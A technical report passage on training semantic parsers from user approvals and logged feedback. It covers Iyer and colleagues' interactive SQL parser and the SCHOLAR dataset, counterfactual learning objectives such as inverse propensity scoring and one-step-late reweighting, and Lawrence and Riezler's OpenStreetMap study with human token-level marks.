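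False approvals do the most damage at the start, when the parser is usually wrong. If users in stage 1 made mistakes at the reconstructed stage 3 rates, and the same share of queries failed to run, the parser would have been right about 23% of the time and about 14% of the approved pairs would have been wrong, compared with 1% in stage 3. Iyer and colleagues measured mistakes only in the final stage, but they warn that wrongly approved queries could reduce accuracy over time. Three days and two rounds of retraining were not enough to show whether a parser that keeps retraining on approvals gradually gets worse.

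### Retraining more often

Retraining frequency is one of the few things the owner of such a system can control directly. Iyer and colleagues used the Geoquery questions to test its effect, with a program in place of the users. They divided the 600 training questions into batches and retrained the parser after each batch. The program approved a query if it returned the same result as the gold query. Otherwise the parser received the gold query, as if a programmer had written it.

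| Questions per batch | Share needing annotation | Annotations out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 70.2% | about 421 |
| 100 | 60.4% | about 362 |
| 50 | 54.3% | about 326 |

Smaller batches required fewer annotations because fewer questions went to an outdated parser. The first parser, trained only on templates, got most of its questions wrong, and it received a quarter of all the questions with batches of 150 but only a twelfth with batches of 50. Each further reduction in batch size saves less, and even with the smallest batches, more than half the questions needed a gold query.

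Paraphrasing helped throughout. Templates helped with the early batches on Geoquery, but not on ATIS, a larger collection of more than 5,000 questions about flights. Iyer and colleagues suggest this is because most flight questions name two cities, and their templates have room for only one.

The simulation assumed that users never make mistakes, so it left out a possible disadvantage of frequent retraining. With live users, a false approval would influence the parser after 50 questions instead of 150. The next users would then be more likely to see the same mistake, and might approve it too. But frequent retraining would also shorten the early period in which the parser is usually wrong and approvals are least reliable. These experiments don't show which effect is larger.

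### SCHOLAR, and what the parser had learned

Iyer and colleagues released the questions from the live study, together with the database, as a dataset called SCHOLAR. They added more questions with queries by hired workers, bringing the total to 816. Their parser, trained on 600 of these, answered 67% of the remaining 216 correctly. They also tried a much simpler method, which finds the most similar training question and reuses its query with the new names. It answered 52.75% of the test questions correctly.

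The dataset is repetitive. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues counted 817 questions in SCHOLAR but only 193 distinct queries, ignoring differences in names. They divided the data so that no query in the test set also appeared in training. On an ordinary split, Iyer and colleagues' parser produced the right SQL for 44% of the test questions. This is lower than 67% partly because Finegan-Dollak and colleagues compared the SQL itself, not its results. On the new split, the parser scored 3%. When told which words were names, it scored 71% on the ordinary split but only 1% on the new one.

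The parser had therefore learned to recognise new wordings of questions whose queries it had already seen, but could almost never write a new kind of query. This may be less of a problem for a search engine. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues accept that the ordinary split is a fair test if the training data covers everything that users will want to ask. The students in stage 3 were new users asking their own questions, and the parser still answered about two thirds of them correctly. The example questions displayed in the interface may have helped by leading different students to ask similar things. Later researchers have preferred the harder test. *Battle of the Large Language Models* (2023), which compared chatbots such as ChatGPT and Bard, used the 315 SCHOLAR questions from the split with unseen queries.

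Finegan-Dollak and colleagues also found that SCHOLAR contained 60 groups of questions that meant the same thing but had different SQL, affecting 152 queries. The loop makes this likely, because the parser wrote some of the queries and people wrote the rest. If a user marks a correct answer wrong, the programmer may well write a correct query that differs from the parser's, and the parser then trains on both styles.

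Some outright errors also survived into published data. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues corrected mistakes in several datasets, including a query for "papers in 2015" with no limit on the date. They do not say which dataset it came from, but the ACL example has the same error.

False approvals do more harm when a parser depends this heavily on queries it has already seen. When a user asks a new kind of question, the parser will almost certainly get it wrong, and only the programmer can supply the missing query. If the user flags the result, the parser gets an example it can reuse for every later question of that kind. If the user approves it, the programmer never sees the question, and the parser won't get that query until someone else asks a similar question and notices the mistake.

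## Learning from logged judgments of another parser's output

Iyer and colleagues could learn from rejected answers because they paid a programmer to write the missing queries. Without a programmer, the owner of a deployed parser has only a log, which records each question, the query that the parser chose, and the user's verdict:

$$\mathcal{D} = \{(x_t, y_t, \delta_t)\}_{t=1}^{n}$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th of $n$ questions, $y_t$ is the query behind the answer that the user saw, and $\delta_t$ is the reward, a number from 0 to 1. With binary feedback, an approval is 1 and a rejection is 0, whereas Clarke and colleagues wrote a rejection as −1. Most of the methods below multiply by the reward, so a reward of 0 removes the rejected query from the calculation.

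The logging parser is the parser in use when users made these judgments. Training a new parser on those judgments is called counterfactual (or off-policy) learning, because it depends on judgments of the new parser's queries that users never made.

### Why operators train offline

Lawrence (2018), in *Response-Based and Counterfactual Learning for Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks in NLP*, gives several reasons to learn from a log rather than update the live parser after every click. A live update can make the parser worse, and users then get bad answers until someone notices. Users who realise that their clicks change the system can also give false judgments on purpose. With a log, the operator can try several algorithms and settings on the same data, and test the new parser on separate questions before releasing it.

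*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) illustrates the danger with the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users taught it to post abuse. For this reason, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, trained their chatbots offline. They collected feedback from live conversations but updated the models only afterwards.

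The price is that nobody judges the new parser's queries during training. The log covers only what the logging parser chose to show.

### Correcting for the logging parser's preferences

Suppose for the moment that the logging parser picks queries at random, according to its own probabilities. For the tutor's question about students with a GPA higher than 3.5, it gives the correct query (with `>`) a probability of 0.2 and the wrong one (with `>=`) 0.8. If 1,000 tutors ask the question and judge reliably, the log will contain about 200 approvals and 800 rejections.

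A new parser gives the correct query a probability of 0.7. The average reward in the log is 0.2, which describes the old parser. Inverse propensity scoring estimates the new parser's average reward by giving each log entry a different weight, $\rho_t$:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi_w) = \frac{\delta_1\rho_1 + \dots + \delta_n\rho_n}{n}, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_w(y_t\mid x_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid x_t)}$$

$\pi_w(y_t\mid x_t)$ is the probability that the new parser, with weights $w$, assigns to the logged query. The propensity, $\mu(y_t\mid x_t)$, is the probability that the logging parser showed that query. Each approval in the example counts $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$ times, so the estimate is $200 \times 3.5 / 1{,}000 = 0.7$, which is correct.

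The method works because the propensity cancels. The logging parser shows query $y$ with probability $\mu(y\mid x)$, so the expected contribution of a question $x$ is

$$\sum_{y}\mu(y\mid x)\,\delta(x,y)\,\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} = \sum_{y}\pi_w(y\mid x)\,\delta(x,y)$$

The right-hand side is the reward that the new parser would earn on average. The cancellation works only if the logging parser has some chance of showing each query that the new parser might produce and users might approve.

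Even then, the estimate can be very inaccurate. Lawrence gives the example of a log with two outputs, one with reward 0.9 and propensity 0.1, the other with reward 0.3 and propensity 0.001. A new parser that gives both outputs a probability of 1 scores $(9 + 300)/2 = 154.5$, although no reward can exceed 1. Almost all of that score comes from the worse output, because the logging parser so rarely chose it.

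### When the parser always shows its first choice

Deployed parsers rarely pick queries at random. Usually only one query or a handful will return the right answer, so showing any but the most probable one would give users more wrong answers. The logging is then deterministic, with a propensity of 1 for the query that the user sees and 0 for every other query.

Dividing by 1 changes nothing, so the formula reduces to the average of the reward times the new parser's probability of the logged query:

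$$\hat V_{\text{DPM}}(\pi_w) = \frac{\delta_1\,\pi_w(y_1\mid x_1) + \dots + \delta_n\,\pi_w(y_n\mid x_n)}{n}$$

This objective, which Lawrence calls deterministic propensity matching, no longer corrects for the logging parser's bias toward certain queries. In the tutor's example, the logging parser now shows the `>=` query all 1,000 times, and the tutors reject it every time. A new parser scores 0 whether it gives the correct query a probability of 0.7 or outputs nonsense. In effect, the objective assigns a reward of 0 to every query that the logging parser did not show. Kreutzer and colleagues cite other researchers' proofs that learning from logs without exploration (trying other outputs) is impossible in general.

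The objective has another flaw when rewards are graded. Suppose the log holds outputs for two questions, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.3. The middle column below gives the score under this objective for several pairs of probabilities, and the last column gives the score after a correction explained in the next part.

| Probability of the better output | Probability of the worse output | Average of reward × probability | The same, divided by the average probability |
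|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.90 |

Raising both probabilities from 0.5 to 1 doubles the score to 0.60, although the parser has learned nothing about which output is better. Raising only the better output's probability gives a lower score, 0.525. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) prove in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* that raising the probability of any logged output with a positive reward always raises the score. For an output with reward $\delta_n$, raising the probability from $\pi_n$ to 1 adds $\delta_n(1-\pi_n)/n$. The highest-scoring parser therefore repeats every logged output with a positive reward, however small.

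Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (2015), call this kind of mistake "propensity overfitting" and show that random logging does not prevent it. In their example, the input is a number from 1 to $k$, the correct output is the same number, and the logging system guesses uniformly at random. A correct output has a loss of −2 and any other output −1 (lower is better), so a perfect system averages −2. If no input occurs twice in the log, a system that repeats the logged guesses gets an estimated loss of $-k$ or lower. With $k = 1{,}000$, it appears at least 500 times better than perfect. If we add 2 to every loss, which should make no difference, a system that avoids every logged guess gets an estimated loss of 0, the same as a perfect system.

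As Lawrence points out, the doubling in the table is harmless when rewards are only 0 or 1. Every positive reward is then a full approval, and the parser should raise the probability of every approved query (assuming the approvals are correct). But the score still does not penalize rejected queries, since each adds 0 to it whatever its probability.

### Dividing by the average probability

One remedy is to divide the score by the average probability that the new parser gives to the logged outputs:

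$$\hat V_{\text{R}}(\pi_w) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\delta_t\,\pi_w(y_t\mid x_t)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\pi_w(y_t\mid x_t)}$$

This reweighted objective is an average of the rewards, with each weighted by its output's probability under the new parser. In the last column of the table, raising both probabilities to 1 leaves the score at 0.60, while raising only the probability of the better output increases it to 0.70. The score also can't leave the range of the rewards, so an estimate like 154.5 is impossible.

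Statisticians call the denominator a multiplicative control variate. When the logging parser samples its outputs, the corresponding average of $\pi_w/\mu$ has an expected value of 1. If the average is 1.3 in a particular log, the numerator is probably too high as well, and dividing reduces the error. Dividing also introduces a bias that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The argument holds only if every output has a positive propensity, so it does not strictly apply to deterministic logs, where the reason for dividing is its effect on training.

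The gradient shows what that is. Write $\bar p$ for the denominator. The gradient in Lawrence's appendix can be rearranged as

$$\nabla_w \hat V_{\text{R}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\delta_t - \hat V_{\text{R}}}{\bar p}\;\nabla_w\,\pi_w(y_t\mid x_t)$$

Training raises the probability of a logged output if its reward is above the current score and lowers it if the reward is below. With binary feedback and a current score of 0.8, an approved query gets an upward push of $0.2/\bar p$, and a rejected query, which now affects training, gets a downward push of $0.8/\bar p$.

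But the reweighted objective is also flawed, because it can give the highest possible score to a parser that has almost no chance of producing the better output. In the last row of the table, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0, yet the score is 0.9, the maximum. The score is a weighted average of the rewards, so it can't exceed the highest reward, and it equals that reward whenever all the weight is on outputs that earned it, no matter how small the total weight is. With binary feedback, suppose users approved 800 of 1,000 logged queries. A parser that gives one approved query a probability of 0.01 and every other logged query a probability of 0 gets a perfect score of 1.

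The probability taken from the logged queries goes to queries that nobody has judged. Lawrence warns that these may be worse than the logged ones, which would leave the new parser worse than the old one. The simplest safeguard is to stop training when accuracy on a separate set of questions begins to fall.

A more thorough remedy is a reward estimator, a second model that learns from the log to predict the reward $\hat\delta(x,y)$ of any output, including outputs that the logging parser never showed. The objective becomes

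$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\big(\delta_t-\hat c\,\hat\delta(x_t,y_t)\big)\,\frac{\pi_w(y_t\mid x_t)}{\bar p} \;+\; \hat c\sum_{y}\hat\delta(x_t,y)\,\pi_w(y\mid x_t)\Big]$$

The sum over $y$ is the reward that the estimator predicts for the new parser's outputs. The first term corrects this prediction where a user's verdict is available. $\hat c$ sets the weight of the estimator, and its best value is the covariance of the real and predicted rewards divided by the variance of the predicted ones. Moving probability away from a rejected query now raises the score only if the probability goes to queries with a high predicted reward. This works only if the estimator is roughly right about queries that no user has seen.

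### Fitting the calculation into small batches

The reweighted objective is hard to use with neural networks because they train on a small sample of the data (a minibatch) at a time, while the denominator and the current score depend on the whole log. Lawrence used batches of 10,000 or 30,000 examples for a simpler model, but a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory could hold at most about 200 for a neural parser.

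Computing the denominator within each minibatch doesn't solve this. If a minibatch has only one output, the objective is $\delta\pi/\pi = \delta$, which doesn't depend on the parser, so the parser learns nothing. Lawrence found that with realistic minibatches, this method did worse than not dividing.

Lawrence and Riezler's solution is the one-step-late objective. They compute the denominator over the whole log with an older copy of the parser's weights, $w'$, then hold it fixed while the parser trains on minibatches of size $m$:

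$$\hat V_{\text{OSL}}(\pi_w) = \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\delta_t\,\pi_w(y_t\mid x_t)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\pi_{w'}(y_t\mid x_t)}$$

From time to time they recompute the denominator with newer weights. Lawrence and Riezler write that this retains all the desired properties of reweighting, but the gradient contradicts them. The denominator does not depend on $w$, so it acts as a constant, $\bar p'$:

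$$\nabla_w \hat V_{\text{OSL}} = \frac{1}{\bar p'}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\delta_t\,\nabla_w\,\pi_w(y_t\mid x_t)$$

Apart from the factor $1/\bar p'$, this is the gradient of the objective without the division. It no longer has the term that subtracted the current score, so a rejected query ($\delta_t = 0$) contributes nothing, and training never directly lowers its probability. The flaw with graded rewards also returns. In the example with rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, if the denominator stays fixed at 0.5, raising both probabilities to 1 takes the score from 0.60 to 1.20.

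A push is the number that multiplies the gradient of a logged query's probability. The next table compares the pushes when users have approved half the logged queries and every logged query has a probability of 0.5.

| Objective | Push on an approved query | Push on a rejected query |
|---|---|---|
| Reward × probability, no division | +1 | 0 |
| Reweighted over the whole log | +1 | −1 |
| One-step-late | +2 | 0 |
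| No division, with 0.5 subtracted from every reward | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The frozen denominator only changes the size of the training steps. Lawrence and Riezler trained with Adadelta, which adjusts step sizes to the recent size of the gradient, so this effect should largely cancel. That fits their finding that computing the denominator once, at the start, made almost no difference to their parser, although recomputing it regularly helped slightly. Rejected queries can still become less likely indirectly, because all queries share the same weights, but this can happen without the denominator too.

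Subtracting a constant from every reward, as in the last row, pushes rejected queries down and is easy to do in minibatches. *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke, 2018) shows that the right constant gives the same solution as the reweighted objective. Joachims et al. don't know the constant in advance, so they train with several values and keep the result with the best reweighted score. They tested this on photographs, using a logging system that mislabelled about 49% of them. Given enough logged verdicts, their network matched one trained on 50,000 correctly labelled images. Their method needs a logging system that samples its outputs and records the propensities. The verdicts in their test came from the correct labels, not from people.

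Whether training should lower the probability of rejected queries depends on how many rejections are mistaken. When a parser is usually right, most rejections can be mistaken, as the example in the first section showed. Lowering the probability of every rejected query would then mostly suppress correct ones, so an objective that ignores rejections would be safer.

Without that push, counterfactual learning from binary feedback comes close to ordinary training on the approved queries. The gradient of a query's probability is $\pi_w \nabla_w \log \pi_w$, while ordinary training uses $\nabla_w \log \pi_w$. The extra factor $\pi_w$ gives less influence to approved queries with low probability under the new parser. For a query of 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the factor is $0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$.

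### Marks on single tokens

A single verdict on a whole query treats one wrong sign like a query that is wrong from start to finish. If users can mark parts of a query, each token $y_{t,j}$ gets its own reward $\delta_{t,j}$, and the token-level objective is

$$\hat V_{\text{T}}(\pi_w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{j}\delta_{t,j}\,\log \pi_w(y_{t,j}\mid y_{t,<j},\,x_t)$$

Here $y_{t,<j}$ stands for the tokens before position $j$. Lawrence takes logarithms to turn the probability of a query, which is a product over its tokens, into a sum. A reward of 0 then removes only one term.

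Apart from the sign and the rewards, this formula is the same as the one for training on gold queries. The token-level objective is supervised training on the logging parser's own query, with the rejected tokens left out. If the tutor marks every token in `WHERE gpa >= 3.5` as right except `>=`, training raises the probability of `gpa` and `3.5` in their positions. It doesn't lower the probability of `>=` in its position or show the parser that `>` belongs there.

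The approved tokens also come after a prefix that may contain errors. The parser learns to write `3.5` after `WHERE gpa >=`, although the correct prefix is `WHERE gpa >`. This training probably still helps because the two prefixes are so similar, but it might not if the mistake came earlier. Suppose the parser had chosen a table called `teachers`, which has no `gpa` column, and the tutor rejected the table but approved the condition on `gpa`. Training would then make the parser more likely to write `gpa` after `FROM teachers`, which produces a query that can't run.

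Lawrence and Riezler combine token-level feedback with one-step-late reweighting by dividing this objective by the same frozen average. Freezing the denominator helps here because log probabilities are negative, so a larger denominator brings the score closer to zero, which counts as an improvement. If the denominator could change with $w$, the parser could improve its score by raising the probability of every logged query, including the rejected ones.

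### Translation logs with and without exploration

The proofs that learning is impossible without exploration would seem to rule out learning from most real logs. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, tested whether it is possible in machine translation, where a program can simulate the feedback.

They started with a German–English system trained mostly on parliamentary proceedings and general web text, and tried to adapt it to TED talks. They also tried to adapt a second system, for French and English, from parliamentary proceedings to news. Each system translated the training sentences for its new subject, about 122,000 for the talks and 30,000 for the news. The reward was each translation's BLEU score, which measures how many words and phrases it shares with a human translation. The learner received only this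 score, not the human translation.

They made two logs for each task, one with the system's most probable translation of every sentence and the other with translations sampled according to the system's probabilities. The table shows how many BLEU points each method added on test sentences, starting from 22.76 for the talks and 25.27 for the news.

| Training method | Talks, first choices | Talks, sampled | News, first choices | News, sampled |
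|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted | +0.67 | +0.58 | +0.94 | +0.81 |
| Reweighted, with reward estimator | +1.41 | +2.04 | +1.05 | +1.18 |
| The same, with the best $\hat c$ | +2.02 | +2.09 | +1.13 | +0.95 |

Tuning the same systems directly on the human translations added about 2.8 points in both tasks, so the best method recovered between a third and three quarters of the possible gain. Only one of the six comparisons between the two kinds of log showed a statistically significant difference. Sampling did better with the reward estimator on the talks, but choosing the best $\hat c$ removed the advantage. The reward estimator was useful even though its predictions for single translations of talks were off by about 15 BLEU points on average.

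Lawrence and colleagues attribute the success of the first-choice logs to implicit exploration. The system always shows its first choice, but the sentences vary, and the same German word leads to different English words depending on what surrounds it. The same English phrase also appears in many translations, some with high rewards and some with low, so the system can learn where the phrase fits. Lawrence adds that this wouldn't work for a system that picks whole advertisements, because an advertisement has no smaller parts that recur in other advertisements.

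The explanation is plausible for semantic parsing too, but it depends on the logging parser sometimes being right. Suppose that parser writes `>=` for "higher than" and `>` for "more than". The new parser may learn from the approved "more than" queries to use `>` in both cases. If the logging parser writes `>=` for every comparison, no approved query contains `>`, and the new parser can't learn to use it from the log. Binary feedback also makes implicit exploration weaker than it was in the translation experiment, because a query with one wrong token should get a reward of 0, while a translation with one wrong word still gets most of its reward.

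The simulated rewards were also more reliable than real users. *Reliability and Learnability* reports a discouraging attempt with real ones.

Researchers trained on five-star ratings of translated product titles from an online shop, but learning failed. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes the failure to unreliable ratings.

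Lawrence and colleagues also tested whether they could predict a new system's performance from a log, which would let an operator skip separate test questions. They used 10,000 sampled translations, because such an estimate can't be made from a log of first choices. The reweighted estimate was 4.00 BLEU points too high for the talks and 7.78 too low for the news. With the reward estimator and the best $\hat c$, the estimates were 6.07 and 0.95 points too high. Training had improved the systems by about two points at most, so errors of this size could easily hide a decline. An operator therefore still needs some questions with gold queries before releasing a new parser.

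### Language models

Reward estimators have since become common in language model training. Developers often train a reward model on human judgments and use it to score new outputs. Kreutzer and colleagues recommended this approach in 2020. They reported that an estimator trained on a few hundred user ratings had significantly improved a neural translation system, but warned that nobody had measured how much bias is introduced by replacing users with an estimator.

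Dividing by the average weight is also still in use. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) describes it as a standard tool for evaluating systems from logs, partly because it has no settings to tune. The paper itself favours additive corrections, such as subtracting a constant.

*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) applies off-policy learning to a language model's prompts. This could make exploration more practical for a database assistant. Improbable queries usually give users wrong answers, but an operator could instead choose at random among several sensible sets of instructions and record the probability of each. These propensities would be known and below 1, so inverse propensity scoring would work again, at least for choosing the instructions.

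Other work uses more detailed feedback than a right-or-wrong judgment. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) includes a rubric for scoring an answer from 1 to 10, mainly by how closely it follows an expert's suggestion. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses no numerical rewards. Its offline stage collects a model's responses and comments on them from users or another model, then trains the model to produce a response that fits a given comment. Rejected responses remain useful as examples of responses that draw negative comments.

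In this report's notation, if $c$ is the comment and $p(c\mid x,y)$ is the chance that output $y$ receives it, the model learns

$$P(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;\mu(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y)$$

Suppose the comment is "right". The logging parser samples the wrong `>=` query with probability 0.6 and the correct query with probability 0.3. Users approve the `>=` query half the time, the correct query 90% of the time, and the remaining queries never. The probability that a query is sampled and approved is then $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ for the `>=` query and $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$ for the correct one. The trained model would return the `>=` query 53% of the time when asked for a query that users would call right.

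## Nine users check map queries: OpenStreetMap, 2018

In the translation experiments, a program computed the rewards. Lawrence and Riezler then tried counterfactual learning with human judgments. Nine users checked the queries of a parser that answers questions about OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers maintain. Training on the log of these judgments improved the parser by about one point out of 100. Lawrence and Riezler say they were the first to show a significant improvement in a semantic parser from counterfactual learning on logged human feedback.

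### Why nobody could supply a query or an answer

Volunteers describe each object on the map with tags, which are pairs of a key and a value. A hotel, for example, has the tag `tourism : hotel`. Experts search the database in a query language, Overpass, and the parser writes queries in a simplified language that runs on top of it. Lawrence notes that only a handful of experts know the simplified language, so the owner could not easily hire a freelance programmer to write gold queries the way Iyer and colleagues did.

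Correct answers were just as hard to get. The database contained 951 hotels in Paris, so a crowd worker could hardly answer "How many hotels are there in Paris?" without miscounting. Questions with "near" or "in walking distance" have no definite answer.

Users could not reliably judge the answers either. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing*, give the example of a parser that counts restaurants when someone asks about hotels. The parser's public website collected judgments of answers through the prompt "Was that helpful?" under each one. In the experiment, people judged the query instead, so the researchers had to convert it into a form they could read.

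### From a query to a form

One question that the original parser got wrong was "closest Florist from Manchester in walking distance". It searched for `landuse : retail`, a tag for shopping areas, instead of `shop : florist`. If we fill in the corpus's template for "closest" questions, the faulty query looks like this:

```
query(around(center(nwr(keyval('name','Manchester'))),
             search(nwr(keyval('landuse','retail'))),
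             maxdist(WALKING_DIST), topx(1)),
      qtype(latlong))
```

The query finds Manchester, searches for retail areas within walking distance and returns the coordinates of the closest one. `keyval` holds a tag, and `nwr` covers the three kinds of object on the map.

A program converts each query into a form with up to eight types of statement. Certain symbols in the query determine which ones appear:

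| Type of statement | Symbol that triggers it | Line for the florist query | Correct mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | `area` | none | – |
| Reference point | `center` | name : Manchester | Yes |
| Point of interest | `search`, or `nwr` if there is no `center` | landuse : retail | No |
| Question type | `qtype` | Where | Yes |
| Proximity | `around` | Around/Near | Yes |
| Restriction | `around` together with `topx` | Closest | Yes |
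| Distance | `maxdist` | Walking distance | Yes |
| Compass direction | `north`, `east`, `south` or `west` | none | – |

The heading above the "Yes" and "No" buttons is "Information found in Question?", so the user compares each line with the question and doesn't need to know anything about Manchester's florists. Users can hover over an unclear tag to see a description from the OpenStreetMap wiki, such as "A place for parking cars".

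### From marks back to tokens

The parser writes the query as a string of tokens:

```
query@2 around@4 center@1 nwr@1 keyval@2 name@0 Manchester@s
search@1 nwr@1 keyval@2 landuse@0 retail@s maxdist@1
WALKING_DIST@0 topx@1 1@0 qtype@1 latlong@0
```

The number after each `@` is the number of parts the symbol contains, and `@s` marks a piece of text. When the user submits the form, a script traces each line back to its tokens. Tokens behind a line marked "No" get a reward of 0, and all others get 1. If the script assigns only `landuse@0` and `retail@s` to the rejected line, the other 16 of the query's 18 tokens get a 1. A single "No" for the whole query would have given all 18 a 0.

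Training ignores the two rejected tokens, so the parser can't learn the right tag from the form alone. This question was in the test set, so nobody judged it, but the trained parser still answered it with `shop : florist`. It probably learned the tag from approved queries for other florist questions in the corpus, through the implicit exploration that Lawrence and colleagues described for machine translation.

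### Errors that the form makes hard to see

Each form lists only what the query contains, so a user can easily miss what the query omits. Suppose someone asks how many railway stations are in the west of Paris, and the parser leaves out `west`. The form shows "Paris", "railway : station" and "How many". All three are in the question, so a user who follows the heading literally will mark every line "Yes". This is the same kind of mistake as in the search for ACL papers that ignored the year, and showing the query in words doesn't reliably prevent it.

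Tags are hard to judge for a different reason. Lawrence and Riezler describe them as generally understandable, but Lawrence writes that users of the public website would need to know the database to tell whether the parser had chosen the right ones. One form in the experiment paired a question about wayside shrines near Nantes with the tag `historic : wayside cross`, which a user in a hurry could easily accept. Tags accounted for 1,248 of the 1,463 errors Lawrence counted in the original parser's test output, so the most common errors were also among the hardest to judge.

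### The experiment

The questions came from NLmaps v2, a corpus of 28,609 questions with gold queries. Lawrence assembled 2,380 of these by hand, mostly from queries that Overpass users had saved. They include "How many schools in Edinburgh have a bus stop less than 200 meters away?" Another part of the corpus consists of shortened versions of these questions, written like web searches.

A program generated most of the remaining questions. It used a public list that links phrases such as "cash machine" to tags such as `amenity : atm`, and filled in templates with places, distances and question types. One result was "capacity Charging stations in Bordeaux".

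Lawrence and Riezler trained the original parser on 2,000 gold queries. They set aside 1,843 questions for choosing when to stop training and 2,000 for testing, which left 22,765 for logs. They scored parsers by their answers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$R$ is the share of all questions that the parser answers correctly, and $P$ is the share of its non-empty answers that are correct. The original parser, which was also the logging parser, scored 57.45 out of 100.

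For the human log, this parser answered 1,000 of the remaining questions. Five queries were invalid, and the nine recruited users judged the other 995. Only one user saw each query, because a deployed system can't expect several people to ask the same question.

Users took 16.4 seconds per form on average, and completed 728 forms in under 10 seconds each. The rest must have averaged more than half a minute. The whole log took about four and a half hours. Users approved every line on 531 forms, or 53% of the total.

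For the larger log, a program compared the parser's output for all 22,765 questions with the gold queries. It gave a reward of 1 to the 46.27% of output queries that were identical to their gold queries. For token-level marks, it compared each pair of queries position by position.

This comparison can give much lower scores than a user would. In the Paris example, leaving out `west` shifts nearly all the later tokens by one place, and the opening token changes from `query@2` to `query@3`. None of the parser's 11 tokens then matches the gold token in the same position, so all 11 get a 0. A user who marked every line "Yes" would have given all 11 a 1.

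### Results

The simplest way to use such a log is to treat the fully approved queries as gold, continue supervised training on them, and discard the rest. This resembles Iyer and colleagues' method without the programmer. The table compares it with the counterfactual objectives from the previous section. Each figure is the gain over 57.45, averaged over three training runs.

| Training method | 995 human judgments | 22,765 simulated judgments |
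|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on approved queries only | +0.34 | +5.77 |
| Reward × probability | +0.59 | +4.35 |
| The same, divided by the average within each minibatch | not reported | +3.49 |
| The same, with one-step-late division | +0.56 | +5.46 |
| Token-level marks | +0.66 | +6.40 |
| Token-level marks, with one-step-late division | +0.99 | +6.96 |

(The paper's text also mentions gains of 7.45 and 6.24 points for the larger log, but these don't match the scores in its own tables.)

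With human judgments, the best method scored 58.44 and was the only one to significantly outperform supervised training on approved queries, which did not significantly improve the parser. With simulated judgments, the best method scored 64.41, and both token-level methods significantly outperformed supervised training.

A gain of one point is roughly 20 of the 2,000 test questions. Lawrence and Riezler examined all the questions that the best parser answered correctly and the original did not. With human feedback, 90% of the corrections were to tags, 6% to the question type and 4% to the query's structure. If these percentages are exact, the number of corrected answers was a multiple of 50, so the new parser corrected at least 50 and, for a net gain of about 20, must have gotten at least 30 or so questions wrong that the original got right.

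### How much the token-level marks helped

On the larger log, where the effects are clearer, token-level marks helped more than one-step-late division. Switching from whole-query verdicts to token-level marks added 2.05 points without the division and 1.50 with it. The division added 1.11 points with whole-query verdicts and 0.56 with token-level marks.

But that comparison exaggerates the value of the marks, because the token-level objective also replaces probabilities with logarithms. Supervised training on approved queries is a fairer comparison because it uses logarithms too. The main remaining difference is that the token-level method also learns from the correct parts of rejected queries, which added 0.63 points in the larger log and 0.32 in the human one.

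The gain from one-step-late division is harder to explain, because the frozen average only changes the size of the training steps. Step size may have mattered, since Lawrence and Riezler also capped the size of the gradient. In the human log, the division made whole-query learning slightly worse (by 0.03 points) and token-level learning better (by 0.33). Individual methods varied by up to 0.24 points between runs, so we can't really tell from the human log which component helped.

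### A small log or mistaken users?

The human log produced a seventh of the gain that the simulated log did. This could be because the human log was much smaller or because it came from people, who could make mistakes.

The difference in size could easily explain the gap. The simulated log was 23 times larger, so the human log produced more improvement per judgment. Size matters a lot when most errors are wrong tags, because the parser has to learn each tag more or less separately. The public list of phrases covers 421 tags, and the human log had only about two questions per tag, compared with more than 50 in the simulated log.

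Lawrence and Riezler could have measured the effect of user error by comparing their parser with one trained on simulated marks for the same 995 queries. They had the gold queries needed to do this, but neither the paper nor Lawrence's dissertation reports the comparison or how often the users' marks agreed with the gold queries.

The published totals allow a rough estimate of how often users approved queries that differed from the gold query. If 46.27% of the queries in the human log also matched their gold queries, about 460 did. Users approved 531 queries, so at least 70 or so of those differed from the gold query, which is about 13% of all those that differed. With chance variation in the sample, this figure could be anywhere from about 7% to 19%, and it would be higher if users also rejected some matching queries.

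Some of these approvals were probably reasonable, though. Will (2021), in *NLMaps Web*, found that the corpus sometimes translates "forest" as `natural=wood` and sometimes as `landuse=forest`. A sensible user might approve either, while the simulation would reject the one the gold query didn't use. The estimate therefore shows that users were more lenient than the simulation, but not how often they were wrong.

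The results also contain a faint sign that users approved some wrong queries. The reward × probability objective, which gives unlikely queries less influence, did 1.42 points worse than ordinary supervised training on the simulated log, where every approval was correct, but 0.25 points better on the human log. This is the expected result if some human approvals were mistaken and the parser was less sure of those queries, but the 0.25-point difference could also be chance.

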